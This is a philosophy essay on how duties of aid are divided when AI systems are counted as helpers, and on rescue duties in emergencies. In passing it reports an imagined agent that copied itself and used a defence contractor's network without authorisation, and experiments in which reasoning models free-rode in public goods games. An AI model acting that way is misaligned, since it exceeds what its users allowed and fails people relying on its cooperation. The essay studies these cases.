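Suppose 10,000 people each need one act of help, and 1,000 equally able humans owe them aid. Each human owes 10 acts of help. If one AI system joins as an equal helper, each share falls only slightly, to 9.99. But if a million running copies of the system each count as an equal helper, there are 1,001,000 helpers and each share falls to about 0.01. In practice, one human in a hundred would have to help one person. If the humans do this and no copy helps, only 10 of the 10,000 people get what they need.

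The humans are as able to help as before, and the needs haven't changed. Yet each human's duty has shrunk to a thousandth of its former size because a company started software that does nothing for anyone in need. If the company ran only 100,000 copies overnight, each human would owe about ten times as much at midnight as at noon.

Only one agent in a thousand complies in this example. Moen (2022), in *Ideal Theory and Its Fairness Role*, defends a similar limit on what institutions may demand of people, but accepts that institutions may have to exceed that limit when compliance is so low that keeping to it does no good.

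Murphy's reply about fairness works only if the AI copies are among those who owe aid. If they aren't, they don't reduce anyone else's share, just as a baby at a restaurant table doesn't reduce what each adult owes. If helping takes nothing from the copies, their share under Murphy's own rule for dividing the work is the whole task, whether they are one agent or a million. The important question is then whether they owe aid at all.

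### Which systems can owe anything

One answer is that no AI system owes aid. *What Do LLMs Want?*, by Cook, Modig and colleagues, states that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, don't want anything because they aren't sentient. If that is right, and owing aid requires wants or feelings, each human's share stays at 10.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI systems are already distinct actors because they make decisions that no human reviews and their goals can differ from those of their makers and users. They want the law to give such systems duties and penalties of their own, whether or not the systems are conscious, because a penalty that sets back a system's goals can deter it. This is a practical argument for legal liability, but it doesn't establish a moral duty to help strangers. Dogs also have goals and respond to penalties,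 and people don't generally think dogs owe aid.

A stricter condition requires a duty-bearer to be able to recognise someone's need as a reason to help, and to act for that reason. A language model can describe a need and explain why it matters. If it also acted accordingly, people who judge moral agency by conduct might accept that it meets the condition, but people who think moral understanding requires feeling would not.

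The size of each share depends heavily on how we handle doubt between these views. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all million copies are duty-bearers and a 90 per cent chance that none is. Averaging the number of helpers gives 101,000 helpers and a share of about 0.1, while averaging the shares gives about 9. Murphy's principle is based on the well-being an agent could expect under full compliance. So if every act of help takes the same sacrifice, and doubt about moral agency works like doubt about other facts, the share to use is about 9. A small chance that the copies owe aid then reduces what humans owe only slightly.

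### Control by an owner

Even a system that could recognise reasons to help may be unable to act on them if its owner decides what it does. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, holds that the law's key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans. Arbel and colleagues agree that the law must connect each AI action to a human, but they don't think this will be enough once systems work for long periods with little supervision.

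Whether the copies count as duty-bearers matters less to fair shares when owners control them. Suppose each of the 1,000 humans owns 1,000 of the million copies. If the copies are only tools, each owner owes 10 acts of help and may use the copies to provide them. If the copies are duty-bearers, each owner and each copy owes about 0.01, but an owner and a thousand copies still owe 10 between them. People in need therefore receive as much help either way, provided that owners must ensure their copies do their share. The 9,990 people go without help only if counting the copies reduces the humans' shares and nobody is responsible for what the copies leave undone.

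Arbel and colleagues describe how that could happen in a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI agent speed up their home internet, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the new set-up has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no one claims the copy that authorised the connection.

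As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold money and computing power, so it would have resources of its own to give. If the million copies belonged to 100 A-corps, and each A-corp counted the same as one human, each human would owe 9.1 acts of help. With 10,000 A-corps, each human would owe 0.9. Owners could cut everyone's share by registering more A-corps, unless shares depended on the resources each A-corp held.

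### One agent or a million

If no owner is responsible for the copies, somebody has to decide how many agents they are. The original in the story and its seventeen copies might count as one agent, because they start out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own tasks and memory.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider several candidates for the individual in a language model, including the model as a whole and a physical instance, meaning a chip running the model at a given time. Two other candidates are defined partly by personas, the characters a model can take on, which correspond to patterns in its internal activity. On the instance-persona view, each stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps to one persona is a candidate mind. On the model-persona view, all stretches with the same model and persona together form one candidate.

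Suppose one model is holding a million conversations on 10,000 chips. It has three personas, and half of the conversations switch persona once.

| What counts as one agent | AI agents | Each human's equal share | People without help if only the humans comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 9.99 | 10 |
| Each persona of the model | 3 | 9.97 | 30 |
| Each chip | 10,000 | 0.91 | 9,091 |
| Each conversation | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 9,990 |
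| Each stretch of a conversation with one persona | 1,500,000 | 0.007 | 9,993 |

Chips are a poor candidate because, as Arbel and colleagues note, a single conversation can move between many of them. The other candidates are harder to rule out. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six coherent ways to think of an AI self: as the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a system together with its tools and surroundings. Two nurses with the same training and temperament are still two people, and the paper similarly warns that repeatedly producing the same disposition doesn't make the results one lasting subject.

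The purpose of fair shares gives some reason to prefer the smaller counts of AI systems. A share of the work may take years, so whoever owes it must last long enough to do it. A model or a long-running agent with a memory might last that long, but a conversation that ends after one answer won't. This reason concerns how to divide work and doesn't settle which of these, if any, have minds.

### What language models give in experiments

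A fair share is what each party would owe if everyone helped, so whether AI systems belong in the baseline doesn't depend on whether they actually help. Their conduct determines how much of their share goes unmet, and several recent experiments measure something close to this shortfall.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and a range of language models. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group. One of these was about saving water in a drought. The models gave altruistic answers more often than the people did.

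However, 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models' extra altruism depended on whether the altruistic option required action. People chose that option about half the time in either case. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing. Aid nearly always requires action, so the models' extra altruism has little bearing on aid.

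Public goods games measure contributions more directly. Each player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does best by keeping their own tokens. People contribute 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens in early rounds and less later, according to research cited in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026).

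Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven AI players play such a game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. They multiplied the pool by 1.6. If all seven shared one pool, a contributed token added 1.6 tokens to the group's total but returned 0.23 to the player who gave it. Each round, players chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. The prompts gave the rules but no goal.

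| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.07 | 0% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69% |

The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, but they didn't all free-ride. If full compliance means contributing all 20 tokens, Llama gave 94 per cent of its share and o1-mini gave 27 per cent. The medium setting of o3-mini fell short of full compliance even though it produced no free riders, giving only a little over half its share.

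A user's instructions can make an even larger difference. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three newer models write strategies that put either the group or the player first, and then turn them into code. They ran each strategy against every possible history of a four-player, seven-round game. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's group-first strategies contributed 68 per cent of the time and its selfish ones 8 per cent. The figures were 67 and 9 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39 and 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

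Many group-first strategies contributed only when enough other players had contributed in the previous round, while a complier in Murphy's sense does a fair share even when others stop. Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the models and instructions of users with higher payoffs. In the public goods game, the total payoff was 65 per cent of the way from the worst possible to the best in groups of four, but 4 per cent in groups of 64, because most users in the larger groups had switched to selfish instructions.

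Developers may be able to change these tendencies too. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) proposes extra training that steers models towards either rational or moral preferences. If instructions and training largely determine what a system gives, that is a reason to hold users and developers responsible for its share.

The games are weaker evidence on whether copies are one agent. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told four models that their partner was either "another AI agent" or the same model. When both players were instructed to favour the common good, models told they were playing themselves gave 0.4 to 2.8 points less out of 10. With selfish instructions, the effect reversed in some pairings. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules each round, no average difference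 exceeded 1.3 points. The partner was a different model in both of these studies, so they test how a model responds to a label, not how copies treat one another.

None of these experiments can show that a model has complied with a duty of aid. Murphy measures a fair share by the well-being sacrificed, and if Cook and colleagues are right, a model loses nothing when it gives up tokens. The pool also returns part of each contribution to the contributor, which aid to strangers usually doesn't. A model that maximises its score in a game hasn't failed in a duty of beneficence, any more than someone who plays poker to win has. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of intent or moral reasoning. Companies have since replaced most of these models with more capable ones.

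### Who counts "from now on"

Murphy's full compliance runs "from now on", so each new calculation starts with the needs and helpers that exist at that time. Suppose the 1,000 humans had ten years to meet the 10,000 needs, with each human meeting one a year. For five years, half of them do their share and half do nothing, which leaves 7,500 needs. If the calculation then starts afresh, each human owes 7.5 more. By the end, those who complied throughout will have met 12.5 needs each, and the others 7.5.

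DiGiovanni objects that compliers still take up the slack left by past non-compliers. He imagines someone who follows the optimising principle from the age of 20 to 50 and then reads Murphy. Those thirty years of extra giving don't reduce what this person owes from then on. Murphy answers that counting from an earlier date would assign some of the work to people who have since died, so less good would get done. But DiGiovanni points out that some past non-compliers are still alive and could make up for what they failed to do. He also suggests dividing what the dead left undone among those who benefited most. An affluent British person might then owe more to poor people in Africa than an affluent Japanese person does, because of British colonialism.

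New AI helpers make the choice of date more awkward. Suppose 1,000 AI systems, each with a duty to help and as able as a human, start running after the fifth year. With 2,000 helpers and 7,500 needs, each helper owes 3.75. If every human had complied from the start, only 5,000 needs would remain and each helper would owe 2.5. A third of each AI system's share therefore comes from failures before the system existed. If the 500 humans who did nothing had to make up for those failures themselves, they would owe 7.5 each, and everyone else, including the AI systems, would owe 2.5.

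If the owners switch off all 1,000 AI systems the next day, the equal share goes back up to 7.5. On Murphy's view, that would be the right result if the systems had broken down. But owners who could switch them back on are refusing to help, and under full compliance they would not refuse. The baseline should therefore include idle systems that their owners could run. For the same reason, it should count the copies that owners would run if everyone who owed aid gave it, not the copies running at a given moment. This count need not change during the day as copies start and stop.

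## Emergencies after the fair share is done

A helper can finish its fair share and then meet someone who will die without help, whichever agents the baseline includes. The rescue may be easy and the person a few feet away, so the helper's only reason to refuse is that it has already done enough.

### The second child and the watch

DiGiovanni tests Murphy's principle with a case of this kind. You and a stranger are walking past a pond where two small children are drowning. Each of you could easily save one child but would ruin a pair of shoes. You wade in, but the stranger runs off. You have the first child in your right arm and can still reach the second with your left, but the water would ruin the expensive watch on your left wrist. If the stranger had stayed, you would have lost your shoes and kept your watch. Murphy's principle therefore seems to let you leave the second child in the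 water.

The case includes a watch because Murphy limits only how much you must sacrifice, so he would not excuse you from a second rescue that required no further sacrifice. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 and the watch $400. Your share under full compliance is $100, but saving both children would cost you $500. DiGiovanni addresses the case to people who are already consequentialists. They agree that a child's life matters far more than a pair of shoes. It also matters far more than a watch, and that is still true after the stranger leaves.

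The example assumes that nobody outside the pond needs help. In Murphy's imagined situation, everyone follows the optimising principle everywhere, so a well-off person would also be giving to distant people for years. Suppose this would cost you $20,000. Losing a $400 watch would then leave you well within the cap, and you couldn't refuse on the ground that you had done your share. But you still might not have to save the child, because Murphy wants the sacrifice made where it does the most good. If $400 would save two lives elsewhere, his principle implies that you should sell the watch and send the money instead of ruining it to save the child. The principle can therefore have the unwelcome result that you needn't save the child, whether or not you have reached the cap.

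### Murphy's replies

Murphy admits that his principle doesn't always match common sense about rescues. As Lambeth sets out, Murphy replies in chapter 7 of his book that finding a drowning child slightly increases what you owe, because under full compliance you would probably have to save the child and bear the loss. But this determines only how much you must sacrifice. On Murphy's view, the rescue is one more opportunity to do good and has no special status.

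In practice, Murphy expects the principle to favour most rescues, because they tend to be easy and very likely to succeed. "Always rescue" is therefore a good rule of thumb. He also thinks rescues should have no special status, since other philosophers, including Peter Unger, have argued that they don't differ in kind from other ways of helping. Rival principles can also conflict with common sense. The optimising principle would require you to walk past a single drowning child if the money needed to replace your ruined suit could save ten children in Eritrea.

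That comparison helps Murphy less than it might seem to, because under the optimising principle one child drowns so that ten others can live, whereas in the watch case the child drowns so that you can keep a watch.

Murphy's last reply is that our reaction is about character. Someone who can coolly leave a child to drown has traits that would usually lead to wrong conduct, so we think badly of that person even when leaving was permissible. Murphy calls this blameworthy right-doing. The reverse, blameless wrongdoing, occurs when someone with an admirable habit of rescuing people follows it even though the same sacrifice would have done more good elsewhere. Murphy also holds that the very poor need not make even the smallest sacrifice to rescue someone, so a destitute person who refuses to make an easy rescue acts rightly, though the refusal may show a bad character.

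We can test this reply by imagining a less callous rescuer. This person has saved every drowning child they ever came across and is distressed to leave this one, but has read Murphy, worked out their fair share correctly and concluded that it is finished. Most people would probably still think that this person ought to have gone back for the child, and callousness can explain little of that reaction.

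Noggle accepts that there is something unfair about owing more because others do less. He discusses a case from Richard Arneson in which a hundred people are drowning and Mel is the only one of a hundred bystanders willing to throw a life-preserver. Noggle says it isn't clear that our sense of unfairness is stronger than our conviction that Mel must throw more than one.

### Alice reaches her limit

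Noggle's objection to caps is more general. Suppose Alice has already given as much as beneficence can require of her, and then passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Saving the child would muddy her clothes. If she owes no further sacrifice, she may walk on, and a theory with a cap would "still congratulate her for being beneficent".

Noggle directs this objection at Murphy, Hooker and Cullity, but it is much less of a problem for Murphy. Murphy counts full compliance from now on, so Alice's past gifts don't reduce what she owes today. If she is alone at the pond, she would probably have to save the child even if everyone complied, so muddying her clothes is part of her share. Murphy's cap gives the unwelcome result only if a second rescuer is there and refuses to help. Hooker, by contrast, adds up sacrifices over time, so his limit protects people like Alice.

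Cullity also counts past sacrifices, but he denies that his view lets Alice ignore the child. She can save the child and subtract the price of the ruined clothes from next month's donation to Oxfam. Noggle replies that this assumes she is still giving in instalments. She might have already given all of a large inheritance to UNICEF, or worked for Médecins Sans Frontières for twenty years. A firefighter might have reached the limit in one afternoon by suffering permanent injuries while rescuing children from a burning school bus. Cullity doesn't want people to be able to make enough sacrifices that they owe nothing more. But if past sacrifices count towards a cap, someone can reach it, and if they don't count, small demands can again add up without end.

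Hooker accepts this result, though he admits that a limit can seem "counterintuitively mean" and asks, quoting Thomas Gray, how it could ever be permissible to "shut the gates of mercy on mankind". He answers that a limit on required sacrifice must leave some point at which a person may refuse to go further. According to Woollard, Hooker made this argument in both 2000 and 2020.

The arithmetic supports him. If the limit is $5,000 and each rescue ruins $20 worth of clothes, a rescuer reaches it after 250 rescues. The limit would mean nothing if the rescuer still had to make the 251st. But this shows only that a single limit on all aid must eventually let someone refuse a rescue at a pond. A moral code could limit donations and set no limit on pond rescues. People who followed it could face an endless series of drowning children, but most of them would never meet even one.

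Noggle would give up the cap. He thinks people must make the welfare of others one of the central projects of their lives, alongside their families and their other deepest commitments. For someone moderately well off, this might mean giving something like a traditional tithe. Passing up one chance to help doesn't show that a person has abandoned the project, any more than skipping one article shows that a student isn't serious about philosophy.

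Some refusals do show a lack of commitment to other people's welfare. Noggle imagines Edmund, who says he is determined to climb six tall mountains and has climbed three at great cost to his other goals. Edmund sees a billionaire's lost necklace at the bottom of a shallow pond, and the reward would more than pay for his next expedition. If he won't wade in to get it, we would hardly believe he still wants to climb the other three. Similarly, Alice can't be truly committed to other people's welfare if she is the only one able to save a child and keeps walking, however much she has given before. Noggle's view is less clear about the fiftieth child in a week, because someone who stopped helping at that point might still care a great deal about others.

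### Woollard's two duties

Woollard limits how much we owe in ordinary giving but treats emergencies separately, in a book that Blair (2015) reviews in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. On her account, we have one duty to contribute regularly to ongoing needs, for example by giving a fairly small part of our income to organisations that relieve poverty. We have a separate duty to make a substantial sacrifice for a stranger when we are personally involved in an emergency. In Blair's example, a rescuer must save a drowning child even if it means a broken arm, but not if it means the rescuer's own death.

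The burden stays manageable because regular contributions are small and large sacrifices are rare. Woollard's argument depends on this rarity. It begins with what it means for something to belong to someone. A car isn't really yours if you can drive it to work only after making sure that nobody needs it more. Your body wouldn't be yours either if you had to make it available to anyone who needed it. But a single rescue that is unlikely to be repeated leaves you in control of your body and your life. Morality can therefore demand a great deal of you in an emergency, provided there is some way to pick out a small set of cases where it does.

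Woollard identifies these emergencies by asking whether you are personally involved. You may be involved because you are physically near the victim, have encountered the victim personally, or are the only person who can help. She doesn't think these features matter morally in themselves, but they suit a rule because they rarely occur and make the victim's need seem especially pressing to the helper. A rule based on them would be fairly easy to teach, since it works with people's natural reactions, so she thinks Hooker could include it in his best code instead of letting Alice walk past the pond. Alice would have to save the child no matter how much she had given to charity, but she wouldn't have to keep giving to charity without limit.

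A duty based on being the only possible rescuer fits badly with Murphy's compliance condition. If you are the only one left because everyone else has gone home, your duty has grown because other people failed in theirs. In DiGiovanni's case, you might not be the only person able to save the second child, since the stranger may still be close enough to come back. But you are near the child and have encountered the child personally, and Woollard holds that either is normally enough to create a duty to help.

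In *Rescue and personal involvement*, Pummer and Crisp (2019) reject that last claim. They argue that other differences could explain our reactions to the cases Woollard uses, and that more carefully constructed cases show that none of the three features is enough by itself. A combination might still be enough, and a typical pond case has all three, so their objection matters more when only one is present.

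Woollard's duty to help in emergencies has a limit, since she allows that someone who faces repeated unusual cases may eventually argue that they have sacrificed enough. Earlier emergencies can count towards this limit, but donations to charity don't seem to. Alice, who has given away a fortune but never pulled anyone out of a pond, must save the child, while someone who has already made great sacrifices in dozens of rescues may have a good reason to stop. Hooker is therefore right that it must be permissible to refuse at some point, but on Woollard's view very few people would ever be entitled to.

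### Bob's Bugatti

Personal involvement doesn't explain every case in which people seem to owe a large sacrifice. In an example from Unger, Bob is a 70-year-old engineer about to retire. He has put all his savings except $3,000 into a Bugatti, a valuable old car that he can't insure, and has parked it near a disused side track. A runaway trolley is heading down the main track towards a trapped child. Bob can press a switch to send the trolley down the side track, but the trolley would then destroy his car, and he would struggle to support himself for the 15 or 20 years he can expect to live.

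Most people would say Bob must press the switch, but far fewer would say he must give his life savings to famine relief, although the loss to him would be the same and the money might save more children. So the size of the sacrifice can't by itself explain the difference. Woollard thinks it also matters what kind of sacrifice it is, how the helper is related to the victim, and how the sacrifice is connected to preventing the harm.

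The connection is unusual in Bob's case because the car is part of the problem. If he had parked it elsewhere, he would have had no reason to let the trolley hit the child. Woollard argues that the car's presence should not change what he ought to do when a child's life is at stake.

The same reasoning might apply to the watch. If you had left it at home, you would have had no reason to leave the second child in the water. But this reasoning can't cover every loss. It doesn't apply to a broken arm, for example, because the rescuer couldn't have avoided that risk by leaving something at home.

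### How often a chatbot meets an emergency

Woollard writes about human beings, who rarely face emergencies. Her view is harder to apply to AI, mainly because a widely used system may face emergencies constantly.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, an average of two per second. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

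These figures are rough, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. They also don't measure how many people were in immediate danger. But even if only one in a hundred of the 1.2 million was in as much danger as the child in the pond, the system would meet 12,000 such people every week, while most human beings never meet one.

It is unclear whether the system is personally involved in Woollard's sense. It isn't physically near the user in the ordinary sense. It may be the only one the user has told, but it usually can't know that, and a friend or a crisis line might be able to help. The strongest reason to think it is involved is that the user has told it directly about the danger, which looks like a personal encounter. If an encounter is enough by itself, as Woollard thinks, the system is involved in every one of these conversations, but it may not be if Pummer and Crisp are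 right.

### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have published rules for these situations. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should refer users to emergency services or give them basic safety information when human life is at risk, whatever instructions it has from the business using it. In the late 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to encourage or enable self-harm. They should listen supportively, encourage the user to seek help and provide crisis resources where appropriate.

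Neither rule depends on how many people the model has already helped. In this respect, both resemble Woollard's duty in emergencies more than Hooker's limit. But Woollard keeps the burden down by requiring large sacrifices only rarely, whereas these rules require a small step that a model can repeat millions of times.

Both companies are much more cautious about intervening without a request. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. It distinguishes this from actively preventing harms that nobody has asked Claude to address, and says Claude's role should put many limits on such intervention. OpenAI tells its models not to take on goals of their own, such as enforcing the law or morality. Under these rules, a model should give a suicidal user the number of a crisis line, but it isn't generally tasked with looking for people in danger and stepping in.

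One reason for this caution is that a system with many users can also make many mistakes. Suppose a system called the police whenever it judged that a user was planning suicide. Each week, it correctly identified 90 per cent of the 1.2 million users who were, and wrongly identified one in a thousand of the other 798.8 million. It would make about 1.08 million correct calls and 800,000 mistaken ones every week. Someone who sees a child go under the water rarely makes that sort of mistake. A cap on the helper's sacrifice would not prevent these mistakes, because most of the harm would fall on the people the police visited.

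### Whether the exception swallows the cap

If emergencies don't count towards the cap, and an AI helper meets two every second, the cap may limit very little, depending on what each emergency requires. Suppose a company's cap on other kinds of aid is $1 million a year, and it must also respond to all 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning. The costs per person below are illustrative.

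| Response to each person | Cost per person | Cost per week | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One automated answer | $0.01 | $12,000 | $624,000 |
| A long automated conversation | $0.10 | $120,000 | $6.24 million |
| A short call with a trained person | $10 | $12 million | $624 million |

If the company responds to each emergency with a single automated answer, the emergency duty costs less than the cap. If a trained person calls instead, the duty costs 624 times as much, and the cap makes almost no difference to what the company must spend. The cap would still apply to the needs of the other 99.85 per cent of users, many of which are much less urgent. It would no longer apply to any needs only if the company also had to treat problems such as unpaid rent or a confusing prescription as emergencies.

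Woollard's reason for keeping emergencies rare also applies less strongly to some AI systems. She wants people's bodies and resources to remain mostly theirs to use. A system that loses nothing by answering doesn't need that protection, however many emergencies it meets. The company that runs it does have resources, so the argument from belonging might protect the company from an unlimited duty to pay for trained staff, but it gives the company little reason to withhold an answer that costs a cent.

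Her allowance for repeated cases leads to a stranger result. If the whole model is one agent, it meets about 120 possible emergencies a minute, far more than most people meet in a lifetime, and might soon be entitled to stop helping. If each conversation involves a separate agent, nearly every agent has met only one emergency and none is entitled to stop. Whether a person in danger has a claim to help would then depend on how we count AI systems, even though their need is the same.

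The allowance is easier to apply if it depends on how much the helper has lost rather than how many emergencies it has met. Suppose the company could stop after losing $1 million in emergencies. At a cent each, it would have to answer 100 million people first, which would take about 83 weeks at 1.2 million a week. It could then refuse to spend one more cent on the next person, which raises the same problem as Alice at the pond. The allowance would work better if it limited expensive help and kept cheap help available to everyone. The company might stop paying for calls with trained staff but would still have to give people the number of a crisis line.

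The allowance may also not apply to the company at all. Woollard offers it to people who face repeated *unusual* cases, such as a walker who finds one drowning child after another. A company that invites hundreds of millions of people to talk about anything can expect some of them to be suicidal every week, which makes it more like the owner of a swimming pool than a passer-by. The owner has to pay for lifeguards for as long as the pool is open, and the lifeguards have to help the fiftieth swimmer in trouble even if they have already saved forty-nine. But the owner has this duty because he chose to open a pool, so it isn't a duty of beneficence, and neither Murphy's cap nor Hooker's would limit it.

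## How much slack those who comply must take up

Strangers who come across an accident share the duty to help, whereas the owner of a swimming pool has an individual duty to help someone in trouble there. If most of the strangers leave, those who stay have to decide whether to do the others' share as well.

In Kugelberg and Stemplowska's case, ten children are drowning and ten adults are on the shore. Any one adult could rescue all ten children, but if every adult helped, each would need to rescue only one. Nine of the adults walk away. If each rescue ruins $20 worth of clothes, the tenth adult's fair share is $20, and taking up the slack by rescuing the other nine children would cost her another $180. Philosophers disagree about how much of that $180 she is obliged to give up.

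### Desertion as one more obstacle

Singer thinks those who comply must take up all the slack. If ten children are drowning and nine of the ten adults present refuse to help, the tenth must save all ten children, just as she would have to if a fallen tree had kept the other adults from the water. Kugelberg and Stemplowska call this the makes-no-difference view. It comes naturally to act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its results and treat other people's refusal to help as one more fact about the situation.

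The refusal can still change what the tenth adult ought to do by making her task harder. Suppose that someone who saves *x* children loses *x*²/2 units of well-being, because each rescue is more exhausting than the last. Ten adults who save one child each lose 5 units in total, while one adult who saves all ten loses 50, including 9.5 for the last rescue. If saving a child were worth 8 units, she should stop after eight children. But she should stop at the same point if a tree, rather than a refusal, had kept the other adults from helping.

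Deontologists, who think that whether an act is right depends on more than its results, can also accept the makes-no-difference view. They usually allow people to refuse very large sacrifices, even ones that would do a great deal of good. That permission depends on how much the rescuer would lose, which is the same whether the others deserted or were stuck behind a tree. If ten rescues together are not too much to ask, the tenth adult must carry out all ten.

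The view leaves out the unfairness of the desertion. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe the worry that a morality that requires compliers to step in makes matters somewhat better for non-compliers and worse for compliers.

### Owing the fair share and nothing more

L. Jonathan Cohen, Murphy and the political philosopher David Miller all defend versions of the view that those who comply owe only their fair share. In a later edition of *The Life You Can Save*, Singer quotes Kwame Anthony Appiah, who agrees: "I cannot be required to derail my life to take up the slack." Appiah objects both to the size of the sacrifice and to having to cover other people's shares. Giving away most of one's income might derail a life, but losing $180 worth of clothes would not, so only the second objection applies in the pond case.

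It is not entirely clear that Murphy would let the tenth adult stop after one rescue. Kugelberg and Stemplowska say he thinks his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, although it would apply to repeated ones. Horton reads him as saying that a rescuer who has saved one child need not save a second if that requires any further sacrifice. Horton's reading fits better with Murphy's claim that rescues have no special moral status.

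Miller's *Taking up the slack?* (2013) considers harms that many agents could avert together, where each agent knows its fair share and some choose not to do it. One example is an agreement on fishing quotas that would stop fish stocks from falling further if every country kept to it. If nine of ten countries overfish, the tenth could save the stocks only by catching much less than its quota, or perhaps nothing. Miller holds that non-compliers, unlike obstacles such as fallen trees, are moral agents who remain responsible for their own failures, so it would be wrong to make compliers make up for those failures.

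Miller (2019), in *Our Responsibilities to Refugees*, illustrates the point with a debt. Ten people together owe money to Brown, and justice requires each to pay only their own part. One of them might generously pay for the rest, but nobody has to unless they all agreed to cover for one another. If the debt is $1,000 and nine people default, the tenth still owes only $100, and Brown is left $900 short. Miller adds that an agreement to cover for one another would encourage people to default, but this prediction about motives is separate from his claim about responsibility.

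The debt analogy is less helpful than it seems. Many legal systems let a creditor recover the whole of certain shared debts from any one debtor, who must then seek repayment from the others. This protects the creditor and leaves the debtors to sort out the unfairness among themselves. If it is reasonable to protect Brown's $900 this way, it is hard to see why nine children should have less protection.

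Miller is writing about justice, which for him means duties that others may enforce. If a country has taken in its fair share of refugees, he thinks nobody may force it to take more. It still has the same humanitarian reasons as anyone else to help people in great need, and he hopes its citizens would vote to be generous. So Miller can say that the tenth adult ought to go back into the pond even though no one may force her to.

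Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, separates duties of justice from duties of beneficence even more sharply. If Jenny runs a food-delivery company for disabled people and Carl has paid for its services, Jenny owes him the food, and he may demand it. If Carl is instead a malnourished stranger she meets abroad, it would be wrong for her to ignore him, but he has no standing to demand her help. Valentini argues that justice does not require people to do more than their fair share of reforming institutions, unless a contract or a role requires it. Justice may even require nothing of them if other people's inaction would make their share pointless. But she thinks beneficence still requires a lot of them.

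Aid to strangers falls under beneficence, so neither Miller nor Valentini gives the tenth adult a good reason to stop after one child. Valentini's exception for contracts and roles could matter for AI helpers, which she doesn't discuss. For example, a company that has agreed to answer every call a clinic's staff miss is obliged to answer them all, however many staff fail to turn up.

### Taking up the slack in dire need

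Zofia Stemplowska, David Owen, Garrett Cullity and Anja Karnein think that compliers must take up slack when the need is dire and the total burden stays reasonable. Their position, like the makes-no-difference view, requires the tenth adult to save all ten children. But they can also say that the nine deserters have treated her unfairly and owe her something.

Karnein argues that what helpers owe people in need is separate from what they owe one another. At the pond, the nine adults who left treated the tenth unfairly, so she could ask each of them for $20 towards her ruined clothes. But she can't respond by leaving nine children in the water, because the children haven't treated her unfairly. Cullity relies on the idea behind the iterative approach, that each further child needs help as much as the first.

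In *'Taking up the Slack' in the Context of Refugee Protection*, Owen (2018) discusses what a group owes, using the example of a neighbourhood swimming spot where children often get into difficulty. The adults train as lifeguards and take turns on duty, but they choose not to penalise anyone who fails to do their part. One day thirty children are drowning and five equally able adults are on duty, so a fair share is six rescues. Three of the adults save four children each and go home. Owen thinks the other two, Alf and Ed, must save nine each, provided that this doesn't put their own lives at unreasonable risk. If they stopped at six, six children would drown, and the people the group was supposed to protect would bear the consequences of its failure.

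Alf and Ed share in that failure because they belong to the neighbourhood that decided against penalties, whereas ten strangers walking past a pond have made no such decision. Owen accepts that his case for *forcing* states to take up slack would face a serious problem if states don't form a community that can make choices together. Stemplowska thinks the argument doesn't depend on a community, because dire need is reason enough. She limits her conclusion to dire needs, and doubts that parents who stay to tidy up after a school event must also do the work of those who slipped away. Her view might require an AI helper to cover for others when someone needs urgent medical advice, but not when someone wants a letter reformatted.

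### Two arguments against fixed shares

To fix each helper's share, we have to choose a moment at which to count the helpers and the people in need. Kugelberg and Stemplowska call any choice of moment arbitrary, and the pond shows why. Suppose the first adult reaches the pond at 10.05 and another arrives every twenty seconds. The first adult's share is all ten children at 10.05, five when the second adult arrives, and one when the tenth arrives at 10.08, although the children's need is the same throughout.

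Murphy might try to avoid the problem by recalculating shares at every moment, since he imagines full compliance "from now on". But then compliers would again have to take up some of the slack. Just after the nine adults leave, they could still turn round, and under full compliance they would, so the tenth adult's share would still be one child. If a minute later they were too far away to return in time, her share would rise to ten, because even full compliance from then on would leave every child to her. Murphy must either calculate shares at one fixed moment or accept that deserters can increase a complier's share by getting far enough away.

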